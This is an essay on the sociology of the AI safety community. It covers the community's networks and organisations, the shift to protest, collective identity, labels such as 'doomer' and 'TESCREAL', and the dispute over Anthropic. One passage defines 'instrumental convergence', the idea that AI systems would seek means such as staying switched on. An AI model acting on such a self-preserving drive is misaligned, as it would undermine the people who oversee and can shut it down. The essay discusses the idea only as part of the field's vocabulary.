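# Movement identity and coalition building in the AI safety community

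## The AI safety community and how sociologists study movements

The AI safety community consists of the people and organisations working mainly to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Their central fear is loss of control, in which companies build systems more capable than people before anyone knows how to make those systems pursue the aims people intend, or how to stop them when they do not. Many members consider this an existential risk, one that could cause human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. The fear dates back to at least 1960, when, as Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* recounts, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that increasingly capable machines could end up dominating people.

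For about two decades the community was a small network that talked mostly to other experts. Since 2023 a growing part of it has held marches, bought advertising and looked for political allies, and its members disagree about what they will lose by doing this. Sociologists have studied similar disagreements in many other causes.

### Origins in two networks

According to its own history (MIRI, 2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the community's oldest organisations, was founded in 2000 by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue intended aims. From about 2006 to 2012 it worked mainly on building communities concerned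 with existential risk and good reasoning. The rationalist community, the network around the forum LessWrong, grew out of that effort.

Effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good, supplied money and staff. Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that these overlapping circles merged into a single "epistemic community", with its own values and its own ways of producing knowledge. They trace it through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Their imagined recruit is a computer science student who joins a reading group, follows the forums, takes a job building language models and spends the evenings on safety papers that other forum members have posted. The community's main funder is Open Philanthropy, now renamed Coefficient Giving, which draws its money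 from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes the result as an intellectual ecosystem that researchers built for themselves outside academia, shedding some of academia's strengths along with its baggage. (Transformer is a newsletter on AI policy, and Coefficient Giving is its main funder too.)

A network like this had good reasons to prefer the inside game (influence through expertise and access) to the outside game (public pressure). It was small, and its members had skills that companies and governments badly wanted. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) looked at the wider population of AI researchers and attributed their early political successes to a coherent shared culture and the bargaining power that comes with scarce talent. On this account, experts persuade best while an issue is new and technical and officials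 have not yet fixed their positions. Belfield expected this opportunity to shrink as AI became more politicised. Temperament mattered as well. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has said that people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits the inside game with the transparency rules in President Biden's October 2023 executive order, the testing and transparency requirements in the European Union's 2024 AI Act, and Britain's AI Security Institute, which hired leading technical staff from the AI companies to evaluate models. Safety researchers inside the companies also won computing power for alignment work. Critics reply that such work can serve as "safetywashing", making companies look responsible while they continue to build more powerful models.

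### The organisations

Nine organisations recur in the debate about public campaigning.

- MIRI did technical research for most of its life. It now seeks an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI.
- The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) does technical and policy research. In May 2023 it published a one-sentence statement ranking extinction risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.
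- The Future of Life Institute (FLI) issued the open letter of March 2023 that called for a pause in training the most powerful systems. It funds other groups and in February 2026 began Future of Life Institute's *FLI launches multimillion dollar nationwide AI regulation campaign* (2026), an advertising and advocacy drive in several US states.
- ControlAI, an offshoot of the AI startup Conjecture, lobbies legislators and runs polished advertising but holds no demonstrations. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* counts as its most notable achievement a statement on extinction risk signed by members of both houses of the British Parliament.
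- Encode began in 2020 as a student organisation and lobbies for AI laws in US states and in Congress.
- PauseAI calls for a pause on advanced general-purpose AI under a binding treaty. Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht in May 2023, and it now has volunteers in more than 15 countries.
- PauseAI US, under Elmore, is a separate organisation with a different approach. The two have fallen out, as the title of the announcement *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* makes plain.
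- Stop AI practises civil disobedience, such as blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter started it in 2024 after a break with PauseAI over lawbreaking, according to Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*.
- Humans First grew out of a CAIS project. It appeared in March 2026 as a nonpartisan group and a month later became a conservative one, under the Tea Party organiser Amy Kremer.

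### The turn to public campaigning

MIRI turned to public outreach in 2023 because its leaders were pessimistic about research and newly hopeful about politics. In 2020 they had judged that the research push they began in 2017 had "largely failed", and they doubted that anyone would solve alignment in time. After ChatGPT came out, the public and legislators were more receptive than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a Senate forum by asking attendees for their probability of a doomsday scenario. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) named public communication and policy change as the new top priority. One MIRI staff member dissented in a footnote to the strategy document, arguing that the institute could do more good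 with technical research aimed at regulators, scientific advisers and company decision-makers.

Events in 2025 strengthened the case for the outside game. The Trump administration rescinded Biden's order and the EU moved to weaken and delay parts of its AI Act, so gains that had taken years of access to policymakers turned out to depend on who held office. Then, in August, a network of super PACs (committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections) called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million from backers including the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It aimed to elect candidates friendly to the industry and defeat the others. Supporters of regulation responded by forming their own PACs. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported that PACs affiliated with the group Public First had spent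 $16.6 million by June 2026. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* noted that a related body, Public First Action, had disclosed only one donor, Anthropic.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president Nate Soares, came out in September 2025 and brought the starkest form of the argument to bookshops. The book was a product of the new strategy. *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024) had listed a book among the institute's planned projects and already contained the line that became the book's title.

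PauseAI has given the fullest argument for why good briefings are not enough. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes argue that the missing piece is a constituency, a body of voters whom politicians can see and expect to act on the issue. A legislator may believe every word of an expert's briefing and still do nothing, because acting would use up political capital and her voters never write to her about AI. They report that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told them she agreed with them but needed more public support. This is one politician's remark, in a post that asks for donations, but the mechanism is familiar in politics. Humans in Control (2026), a group founded that January, has acted on the same diagnosis and wants to make AI safeguards a real issue in the 2028 US election.

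### What movement research studies

Researchers who study social movements ask why people act together to press demands on the powerful, what keeps them together, and how governments and bystanders respond. The standard definition of a movement comes from the American sociologist Charles Tilly. In *Social Movements, 1768-2004* (2004), he defines it as the combination of a sustained campaign of public claims on authorities, a repertoire of actions such as marches, meetings and petitions, and repeated displays of worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. These displays support what Tilly calls identity claims, which assert that "we" are a united force to be reckoned with.

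Each quality has visible signs. Sober dress and clergy in the front row indicate worthiness, matching banners and common chants indicate unity, and petition signatures and full streets indicate numbers. People show commitment by braving bad weather, turning out despite old age or disability, or making serious sacrifices. In July 2026, a little over thirty people marched against a planned data centre in Kenilworth, New Jersey, on a national day of protest that Humans First had called. Rain was flooding the roads and wildfire smoke had made the air unhealthy. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that the local organiser took a megaphone and pointed out a woman in a wheelchair who had come with a tank of oxygen. In Tilly's terms, the march showed strong commitment but weak numbers.

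Tilly thought that worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment roughly multiply one another. Strength in one can make up for weakness in another, but a movement that entirely lacks one of them has little force. This explains much of what AI campaigners argue about. A hunger strike, like the one Michael Trazzi held for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices, shows strong commitment and needs very few people. A broad alliance adds numbers but puts unity at risk. PauseAI divides the work. Da Rui and Fournes expect many short letters from constituents to supply numbers and commitment, and practised volunteers who meet politicians in person to supply worthiness.

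### How researchers gather evidence, and where each method fails

In a case history, a researcher follows one movement closely through documents and earlier scholarship. Case histories can show the order of events and why people acted, but they are poor evidence of what would have happened without the movement. Researchers also tend to pick famous cases, which are often successes, and they can disagree about what counts as a social movement. Tilly dated the social movement to the eighteenth century, but Ebbinghaus (2024), in *Decoupling social movements from modernity*, applies Tilly's criteria to the German Peasants' Revolt of 1524 and 1525 and finds that it qualifies.

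Protest event data record the date, place, demands and size of demonstrations, usually from newspaper reports. They allow comparison across years and countries, but they are biased towards the large, violent or nearby events that newspapers cover, and they miss quiet ones. The size estimates are also unreliable. When PauseAI marched in London in November 2026, Anadolu Agency's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* reported hundreds of people, while Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, gave around 1,000. The earlier London march that PauseAI had called the largest AI safety protest to date drew 300. The protests therefore probably grew during 2026, but whether they doubled or tripled depends on which report is used.

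Ordinary opinion polls measure how many people hold a view. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that 72% of the British public would feel more comfortable with AI if laws regulated it, up from 62% in 2023. A panel survey questions the same people several times, so a researcher can also see who changed their mind and whether they did so after a protest. But people drop out between rounds, and those who stay may care more about politics than those who leave. Other events between rounds can also change opinions. If a chatbot scandal breaks in the week of a march, a researcher cannot separate their effects from the survey alone.

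Experiments deal with that problem by assigning people at random to read or watch different things. *How Tilly's WUNC Works* developed a questionnaire to measure how worthy, united, numerous and committed (WUNC) a movement looks, then used three online experiments to test whether those perceptions help to explain bystanders' readiness to take part. The results broadly supported Tilly, and the perceptions were also associated with judgements that a movement was legitimate and effective. Such experiments give stronger evidence about cause but are less realistic, since reading about a movement on a screen is very different from living through months of its protests. The participants were also all bystanders, while Tilly's theory covers authorities too, and legislators thinking about their next election may judge a crowd quite differently.

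### A research field, an interest group or a movement?

Tilly's three elements are a better test of whether a group is a movement than what the group calls itself. PauseAI describes itself as an "international citizens' movement", but Tilly opens with several activists who claimed the word "movement" for whatever they were building. The parts of the AI safety community meet his three elements to very different degrees.

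Alignment researchers at companies, universities and institutes form a research field with unclear boundaries. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) start from the simple view that a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI, and show that researchers and organisations often talk as though the field were narrower. The term "epistemic community" fits the field well because it has an unusually strong culture and a policy agenda. The field does not need mass mobilisation, and most of its members have never attempted it.

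ControlAI, Encode and the policy sides of MIRI and CAIS are closer to interest groups. They meet Tilly's first condition by making sustained claims on governments, but they usually rely on briefings, draft bills and advertisements.

PauseAI and PauseAI US come closest to Tilly's definition, with local groups, public demands and regular demonstrations, but they have been weakest on numbers. Stop AI has shown more commitment than either, with arrests and a hunger strike, but has far fewer people. As late as June 2025, a writer from Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest, argued in Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* that no movement was holding AI to account, and that there was only scattered resistance by screenwriters, technology workers and victims of faulty facial recognition. That judgement was soon out of date. On 20 October 2026, activists held a nationwide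 walkout to "freeze" AI. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists a nurses' union and climate groups among the partners, as well as AI safety organisations.

Humans First is the hardest to place. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) notes that it calls itself a grassroots conservative organisation, while its critics on the right call it astroturf, meaning funded and organised pressure made to look spontaneous. The critics have a point about its origins, since CAIS incubated the group and lent it money that it had not repaid by the summer of 2026. But the public feeling at Kenilworth was real. People had come to stop a data centre, and hardly any of those who spoke to Transformer knew more about Humans First than its name. A movement of such people could grow large around the AI safety community without belonging to it.

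## Shared identity and the labels attached to it

The marchers at Kenilworth shared an opponent with the AI safety community, but few of them would have said they belonged to it. In sociological terms, they lacked a collective identity with it. The standard definition of collective identity, from Francesca Polletta and James Jasper's *Collective Identity and Social Movements* (2001), is an individual's "cognitive, moral, and emotional connection with a broader community, category, practice, or institution". Roughly, a person thinks of herself as part of the group, feels she owes its members or their cause something, and feels warmly towards them, including those she has never met.

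Shared identity is easy to confuse with ideology, interest, membership and labels. An ideology is a set of beliefs, and a person can hold one while disliking everyone else who does. An economist might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and still dislike the rationalist forum LessWrong. An interest is what someone stands to gain or lose. A voice actor whose work AI replaces has an interest in regulation even if she feels no tie to others who want it. Membership is a formal status, such as being on PauseAI's list or a company's payroll. A label is a public name for a group, and opponents can attach one to people who reject it.

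In *Identity Politics, Consciousness Raising, and Visibility Politics*, Whittier instead defines collective identity as a group's definition of itself, along with its shared beliefs, symbols and rituals. She calls an individual's sense of belonging "social identity". The two definitions require different evidence. A questionnaire can measure how attached individuals feel, but to learn how a group defines itself, a researcher has to watch its members argue about who belongs, as people in the AI safety community often do.

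### Boundaries, consciousness and negotiation

In a 1992 study of lesbian feminist communities in the United States, Verta Taylor and Nancy Whittier divided collective identity into three components. Boundaries mark who is in the group. Consciousness is the group's shared account of its situation and what to do about it. Negotiation is the everyday work of living by the identity and changing what it means to outsiders. In her later chapter, Whittier calls negotiation the "politicization of everyday life".

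Language does much to set the AI safety community apart from outsiders. At a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026, one sign demanded a pause "if you aren't CONSISTENTLY CANDID", according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The joke makes sense only to people who remember how OpenAI's board explained its dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023. The article's title is another example, since people say "normies" only when they don't consider themselves normies. The community also has a canon, including Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), and forums with their own ranks. On LessWrong, an established user's vote counts for more than a newcomer's.

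Concern about losing control of AI is central to the community's identity. Members often express this concern as "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability of catastrophe. One member may say 10% and another 95%, but they will still recognise each other as part of the same community because both think the probability is worth estimating. Many outsiders find the habit of giving a number stranger than any particular estimate.

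The AI safety community differs here from the groups for which Taylor and Whittier designed their scheme. Feminist consciousness included an account of how women had been wronged, which women could reach by comparing their own experiences. Members of the AI safety community have no common injury to compare, because loss of control over AI would harm everyone and has not happened yet. They come to their shared account mostly through reading and argument, so the boundary between members and outsiders is based on education.

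Negotiation is clearest in decisions about work and money. Some members give away a tenth of their income or choose a career by its expected effect on AI risk. The most contested choice is whether to work at an AI company. Many members consider a safety job at a leading company the most useful thing a talented person can do, while many protesters consider it a betrayal. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that both Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*).

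Whittier observes that identity movements often want to remove the barriers between themselves and the mainstream while also organising around what makes them distinct. Similarly, AI safety campaigners who want a mass following must make the community easier to enter, but some members value it because entry takes effort.

### Five labels

Career advisers at 80,000 Hours, local effective altruism (EA) groups and many donors openly use the label **"effective altruist"**. Others with close ties to the movement avoid it. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder now called Coefficient Giving, but she told *Wired* in 2025 that she did not identify with the term and thought it a bit outdated. People view the label differently in different places. A former Biden official, quoted in Transformer, told Politico that Silicon Valley sees EAs as "one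 step to the right of Elizabeth Warren", while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil". Akshyae Singh, who trains online creators to talk about AI safety, says that people everywhere else usually respond, "Who are you guys?"

People around LessWrong use the label **"rationalist"**, often with a qualifier such as "aspiring" or "adjacent". It refers to a project of reasoning better, so it carries no commitment to altruism, and some rationalists insist that they are not EAs. The word can mislead outsiders who know rationalism as the philosophy of Descartes and Leibniz. People who know the scene associate it with Berkeley group houses and long blog posts. It has also become associated with the Zizians, a small breakaway group, and prosecutors have charged several people linked to that group with murder.

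**"AI safety"** is the most useful of the five labels and the least precise, because researchers, companies and campaigners all accept it. A parent may take it to mean protecting children from chatbots. Within the community it usually means preventing misuse and loss of control. Some EA organisations prefer to talk about making AI "go well" because they think "safety" suggests only technical work. Researchers in AI ethics, who study harms such as discrimination, often reject the label. Governments have moved away from it for other reasons. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the Trump administration removed "safety" from the name of the American equivalent.

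**"Doomer"** is mainly a word opponents use, though some pessimists have accepted it. Accelerationists, who want companies to build AI as fast as possible, use it to dismiss arguments about risk as a product of temperament. It covers both people who fear a 10% chance of disaster and people who consider disaster nearly certain. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that being called a doomer makes him angry. Since the attack on Altman's home in April 2026, the word has also carried a suggestion of violence.

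Newer campaigns such as Humans First, Humans in Control and Sapiens First have built their names around being **"pro-human."** *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) introduced another, Team Human, which demands an international agreement to slow AI down. The label needs no explanation, and people as different as trade unionists and pastors can adopt it. It also implies that the other side is against humans, which accelerationists reject. Some people inside the community are uneasy with the label for a different reason. They think future AI systems might deserve moral consideration, and the label takes the human side in advance.

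### FTX and the argument for leaving EA behind

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the best-known example of "earning to give", the EA idea of taking a high-paying job to donate the earnings. His Future Fund had committed more than $100 million that year to AI safety and other work on the long-term future. The fund's staff resigned within days, and organisations that had planned around its grants had to find other funding. FTX had also invested about $500 million in Anthropic. In 2023 FTX's bankruptcy lawyers sought records from CAIS about $6.5 million it had received. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud that November, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

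Rethink Priorities, a research group close to EA, surveyed the EA community a month after the collapse. Around half of the respondents said the collapse had given them concerns about the community's norms, its central organisations or their leaders, and more than 30% said they had substantially lost trust in EA's public figures. Average satisfaction with the community fell only slightly and stayed positive. The survey probably understates the damage, because people who left in disgust were unlikely to take it.

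Few people knew the name effective altruism, so the effect on the general public was limited. In April 2022 Rethink Priorities asked a sample of more than 6,000 people, weighted to represent American adults, whether they had heard of it. By a lenient standard 6.7% had, but only 2.6% also showed some sign of knowing what it was. FTX made the name better known, and in a bad way, but awareness had been so low that the damage was mostly among journalists, legislative staff and technology executives, the people the inside game depends on. Many in Silicon Valley turned further against EA a year later, when an OpenAI board that included two people with EA ties dismissed Altman and then had to take him back.

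The collapse of FTX strengthened an existing argument for separating AI safety from EA. People can worry about AI without holding a view on charity, farm animals or people who will live in a thousand years. Some people work on the problem full time because they fear for their own families, and an EA reading group is a poor fit for them. Separation might also help EA, since AI has been crowding out its other causes. The separation has already begun. A student who wants to work on AI safety can now take a course, join a research programme and find a job without attending an EA event.

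Defenders of the tie to EA reply that nobody yet knows which work on AI will matter, so it helps that EA trains people to keep asking whether they should be doing something else, while a professional field tends to reward them for carrying on. They also argue that an explicitly moral community helps people resist the money and status AI offers. Critics doubt this second claim because so many people from EA now work for AI companies, particularly Anthropic. The defenders can answer that EAs also do a large share of the least glamorous work, in small projects that pay badly.

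Estimates of how many AI safety workers identify with EA rest mostly on insiders' impressions. Insiders say the proportion is low in companies' trust and safety teams and high in small nonprofits. Even in a careful survey, it would be hard to define who counts as EA, because many people share the movement's values, donors and friends but reject the label.

Changing the name alone would achieve little. According to Transformer, it is now very hard to separate the public's perception of AI safety from EA, since the two share donors and speakers. If a group drops the label but keeps the same funder, any reporter who reads its grant records can easily write a story about concealment. A public campaign loses little by leaving EA out of its leaflets, because most readers have never heard of it, but it will still need to be open about its funding.

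### The TESCREAL critique

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have given the community a label that hardly anyone in it accepts. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. Gebru left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models, and Torres once belonged to the longtermist movement. They argue that these movements should be treated as a single bundle because they share members and descend from twentieth-century eugenics. They say the movements inherited the eugenicists' idea that intelligence is one measurable quantity and that more of it is better. They also say the movements promise that a superintelligence would build a utopia and warn that it might cause an apocalypse, and that this fear becomes a reason to build it before someone worse does.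 If they are right, AI safety and the race to build AI are parts of the same project.

Critics reply that an idea's origins are not evidence of whether it is true, and that statistics and birth control also have eugenicists in their history. They also object that the bundle groups people who disagree about most things. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who defend a left-wing version of transhumanism, argued in 2023 that the acronym works like a conspiracy theory and leaves out progressive futurists who do not fit it. Critics add that concern about AI does not depend on longtermism, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill everyone alive today.

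The historical part of the critique is stronger than these replies suggest. Transhumanist mailing lists of the 1990s brought together several people who later shaped AI safety, including Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and "build it before someone worse does" is a fair summary of how more than one AI company began. The critique is less convincing when it extends from the founders to everyone now in the field, because a 24-year-old who studies how to monitor AI agents may never have heard of cosmism.

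*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) extends the critique from ancestry to published research. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research rose from 0.5% of accepted papers to 6.4% and overtook ethics research. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none made it central. Only 11% of them mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers.

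Part of this result follows from the method. Silva and Oduro assigned each paper to exactly one field, and they defined ethics as research on harms such as discrimination and safety as research on misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk. A paper mainly about racial discrimination would therefore count as ethics almost automatically. The figures still show where the field draws its boundary, since the definition follows common institutional usage. They are much weaker evidence about why the boundary is there, and they provide no evidence on whether eugenics is the cause.

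### People who do not fit the labels

A researcher at Google DeepMind who studies the inner workings of language models might never call herself an EA or a rationalist, and might say only that she does machine learning. Her job title doesn't show whether she has the collective identity. If she reads the community's forums, has a p(doom) and would feel that she had let people down by leaving for a team that improves video compression, she has the identity and merely dislikes its names. If she would take a better offer from that team without guilt, she works in AI safety but does not share the identity. A survey would therefore miss her in the first case if it counted labels, and wrongly include her in the second if it counted job titles.

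A populist who opposes superintelligence on religious grounds poses the opposite problem. He may want what MIRI wants, a halt to the race, but for an unrelated reason. If building a godlike machine is idolatry, it is wrong even if engineers know how to control it. Most of the AI safety community objects only conditionally. Many members would welcome a superintelligence they knew to be safe, and some look forward to it. The populist and the community share a demand but almost no consciousness, in Taylor and Whittier's sense. Joe Allen, who attacked transhumanism in his book *Dark Aeon* and on Steve Bannon's *War Room*, comes close to this type. In November 2026, his name and that of MIRI's president, Nate Soares, appeared on the same public statement.

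### Is Anthropic part of the community?

That statement concerned Anthropic. Its seven founders left OpenAI because they wanted a company that put safety first, and Anthropic has hired heavily from the AI safety community. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes responsible AI development as a core part of the company's identity. Anthropic's leaders share the community's view of the danger, but they also build some of the most capable AI systems in the world. On 19 November 2026, the company began trading on the stock market after raising more than $81 billion in the largest initial public offering ever.

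CAIS organised *The MisAnthropic Statement* and published it the day before. The signers accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the three charges CAIS made in support of this conclusion. Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage. In February it weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, its document of safety commitments, by dropping its unilateral promises to pause. CAIS also says that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

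Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the press release, presented the signers as a "rare coalition", and the list bears that out. It includes:

- leaders of the community's campaigning groups, among them Soares, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, and, despite their split, the heads of both PauseAI and PauseAI US;
- academics from outside the community, such as the psychologist Steven Pinker, the legal scholars Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics;
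- critics of the AI safety community, including Torres, who signed as an "Anti-TESCREAL Activist";
- accelerationists and advocates of open AI models, such as Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face.

*AISN #86* reports that the total had passed 1,000 by 24 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). None of the signatories whom CAIS displays on the site lists an affiliation with Coefficient Giving, 80,000 Hours or METR, a well-known nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Staff at such places may have kept quiet out of professional caution, or because they deal with Anthropic, so their silence does not prove that they disagreed. But the displayed signatories from within the community come mostly from its campaigning side, and this division resembles the older one between the outside game and the inside game.

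In Whittier's account of feminism, many Black and multiracial feminists held that someone without a commitment to anti-racism was not fully a feminist. Anthropic's critics inside the AI safety community are setting a similar condition when they say that nobody who races to build superintelligence can claim the safety label. Most of the other signers have no stake in who belongs to the community. Verdon, for example, probably has no wish to protect AI safety's reputation, but he could sign because the text also attacks a company that, in the signers' view, wants to amass power.

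Soares, writing as So8res (2026), makes the insider's version of the case in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. He admits he is unsure whether it is right to build a dangerous technology because one expects to do it more safely than others. But he argues that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it, and that Anthropic has not done this.

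Anthropic's defenders start from those same circumstances and argue that if other companies will build superintelligence anyway, it is better to have a careful one at the front. Coxon attributed this belief to his former colleagues but rejected it himself. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reports him saying that they expect no one else to act responsibly. On the day of the offering, Dario Amodei called the pull between safety and progress one of the company's "central tensions". He compared AI development to a car that can suddenly go at 200 miles an hour, and said that Anthropic had chosen to drive at 90 and use the surplus to build its models in the right way. He has also called for mandatory government vetting of the most advanced systems, and he and his co-founder Jared Kaplan backed an international effort to develop ways of slowing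 AI down.

Defenders can also cite a ranking by the Future of Life Institute, whose chair, Tegmark, is a critic of Anthropic and signed the statement. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that the institute's 2026 AI Safety Index ranked Anthropic first of nine companies, with a C+. Three of the others received an F. The ranking and the statement are consistent, because a company can be the safest in its industry and still be unsafe, but they give a prospective employee very different impressions.

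After a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had circulated became public in October, Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, defended the draft by saying that it turned existing proposals into legislative language and left out some things the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz, a widely read blogger from the rationalist community, replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that a company that circulates a bill is showing what it is asking for. After reading the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering, Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company would accept outside evaluators but would otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Amodei's picture of a driver who has already eased off.

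By the definitions at the start of this section, many of Anthropic's employees belong to the AI safety community. They feel connected to it, use its language and often have friends among the protesters outside. Whether the company belongs depends on how the community defines itself, and its members have not agreed on that. Dustin Moskovitz, the community's largest donor, is also divided. Matrice Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, relayed a *New York Times* report that he was one of Anthropic's earliest investors and stood to make billions from its public offering. He told the newspaper that he and his wife had invested to promote safety, but he has also written on social media that Anthropic is moving too fast for society to control.

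## What shared identity does to the community's judgement

Moskovitz has billions at stake in a company he worries about, and many members of the AI safety community face a smaller version of his problem. They have to judge companies where their friends work and arguments they have built their careers on. Belonging to the community affects how well they judge these things, sometimes for the better.

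### What a close community gains

People who trust one another share unfinished work and admit mistakes sooner. A common vocabulary also saves time. One example is "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Two researchers who know the term can skip background that strangers might need an hour to cover.

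A group also makes it easier to hold an unpopular view early. In 2010, a computer scientist who told her department that AI might kill everyone risked looking foolish, but that risk was easier to bear because a few hundred other people took the idea seriously.

Shazeda Ahmed, a critic of the field whose study with colleagues described the community as an "epistemic community", noticed this benefit too. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, she said that people seemed to most want somewhere to discuss these ideas without stigma. She also said that forum members built on each other's work very quickly and without peer review because they thought the problem was urgent.

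Ahmed and her colleagues began in 2022 by looking at who received money from FTX's Future Fund. Their main finding is that how the community recruits people and how it produces ideas reinforce each other. Each step a newcomer takes is reasonable, but the same fairly small circle influences what she believes, what she works on and whether she gets paid for that work.

The study explains how beliefs spread but does not test whether they are true. Ahmed and her colleagues started from FTX's grants, which drew attention to the parts of the field closest to effective altruism. They also did not study other fields in the same depth, so they cannot show that AI safety is more closed than any other young speciality with a few famous books and a few large funders.

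### Identity-protective cognition

One well-studied danger of group loyalty is identity-protective cognition, the tendency to judge evidence in whatever way keeps a person in good standing with her group. Dan Kahan, the legal scholar who developed the idea, pointed out that this can make sense for the individual. One voter's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but she can lose friends if her group rejects it. Kahan also claimed that people who reason well do this more, because they are better at finding fault with evidence they dislike. *Analytic Thinking and Political Orientation in the Corona Crisis* contrasts this with the classical account, in which careful thought makes beliefs more accurate.

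In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013) tested the claim with a table of four numbers. They told some participants that the numbers came from a trial of a skin cream, and others that they came from cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives a version of the gun problem in which crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. Many people compare 223 with 107 and conclude that gun control increases crime. But crime rose in a smaller proportion of the cities with gun control (about 75%) than of those without (about 84%).

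When the table was about skin cream, the most numerate participants did much better than the rest. When it was about guns, people did better if the correct answer suited their politics, and the gap between liberals and conservatives was widest among the most numerate.

The finding about numerate people has not held up well. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) repeated the task on five contentious issues with a large probability sample of Americans. People were again more accurate when the answer suited their politics, even after the researchers controlled for their prior beliefs. But more numerate people were more accurate whether or not they liked the answer. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* also found biased reasoning, but its evidence on whether numeracy changes the size of the bias was inconclusive.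 *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, with 1,114 participants, found no politically motivated reasoning about subjects such as masks, vaccines and lockdowns.

Bias towards one's own side appears in some settings but not others, and the evidence that skill makes it worse is weak. This is fairly good news for a community that prides itself on careful reasoning, although skill did not remove the bias in Stagnaro and colleagues' study. None of these experiments was about AI. Party loyalty may also be a poor guide to the pressures on an alignment researcher, who can lose her salary and friends if she changes her mind.

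A psychologist could easily adapt Kahan's design by showing alignment researchers the same table twice, once as evidence that a dangerous behaviour is becoming more common in AI models and once as evidence that it is becoming less common.

### Deference and departure

Members can also go wrong by trusting each other too much. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked what mistakes the community had made. Nine thought it relied too heavily on abstract theoretical arguments, particularly those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Eight called it too insular. Four said members did not think enough for themselves, and one of them, Alex Turner, complained of "hero worship". Ole Jorgensen suspected that "there's probably lots of people deferring when they don't even realize they're deferring".

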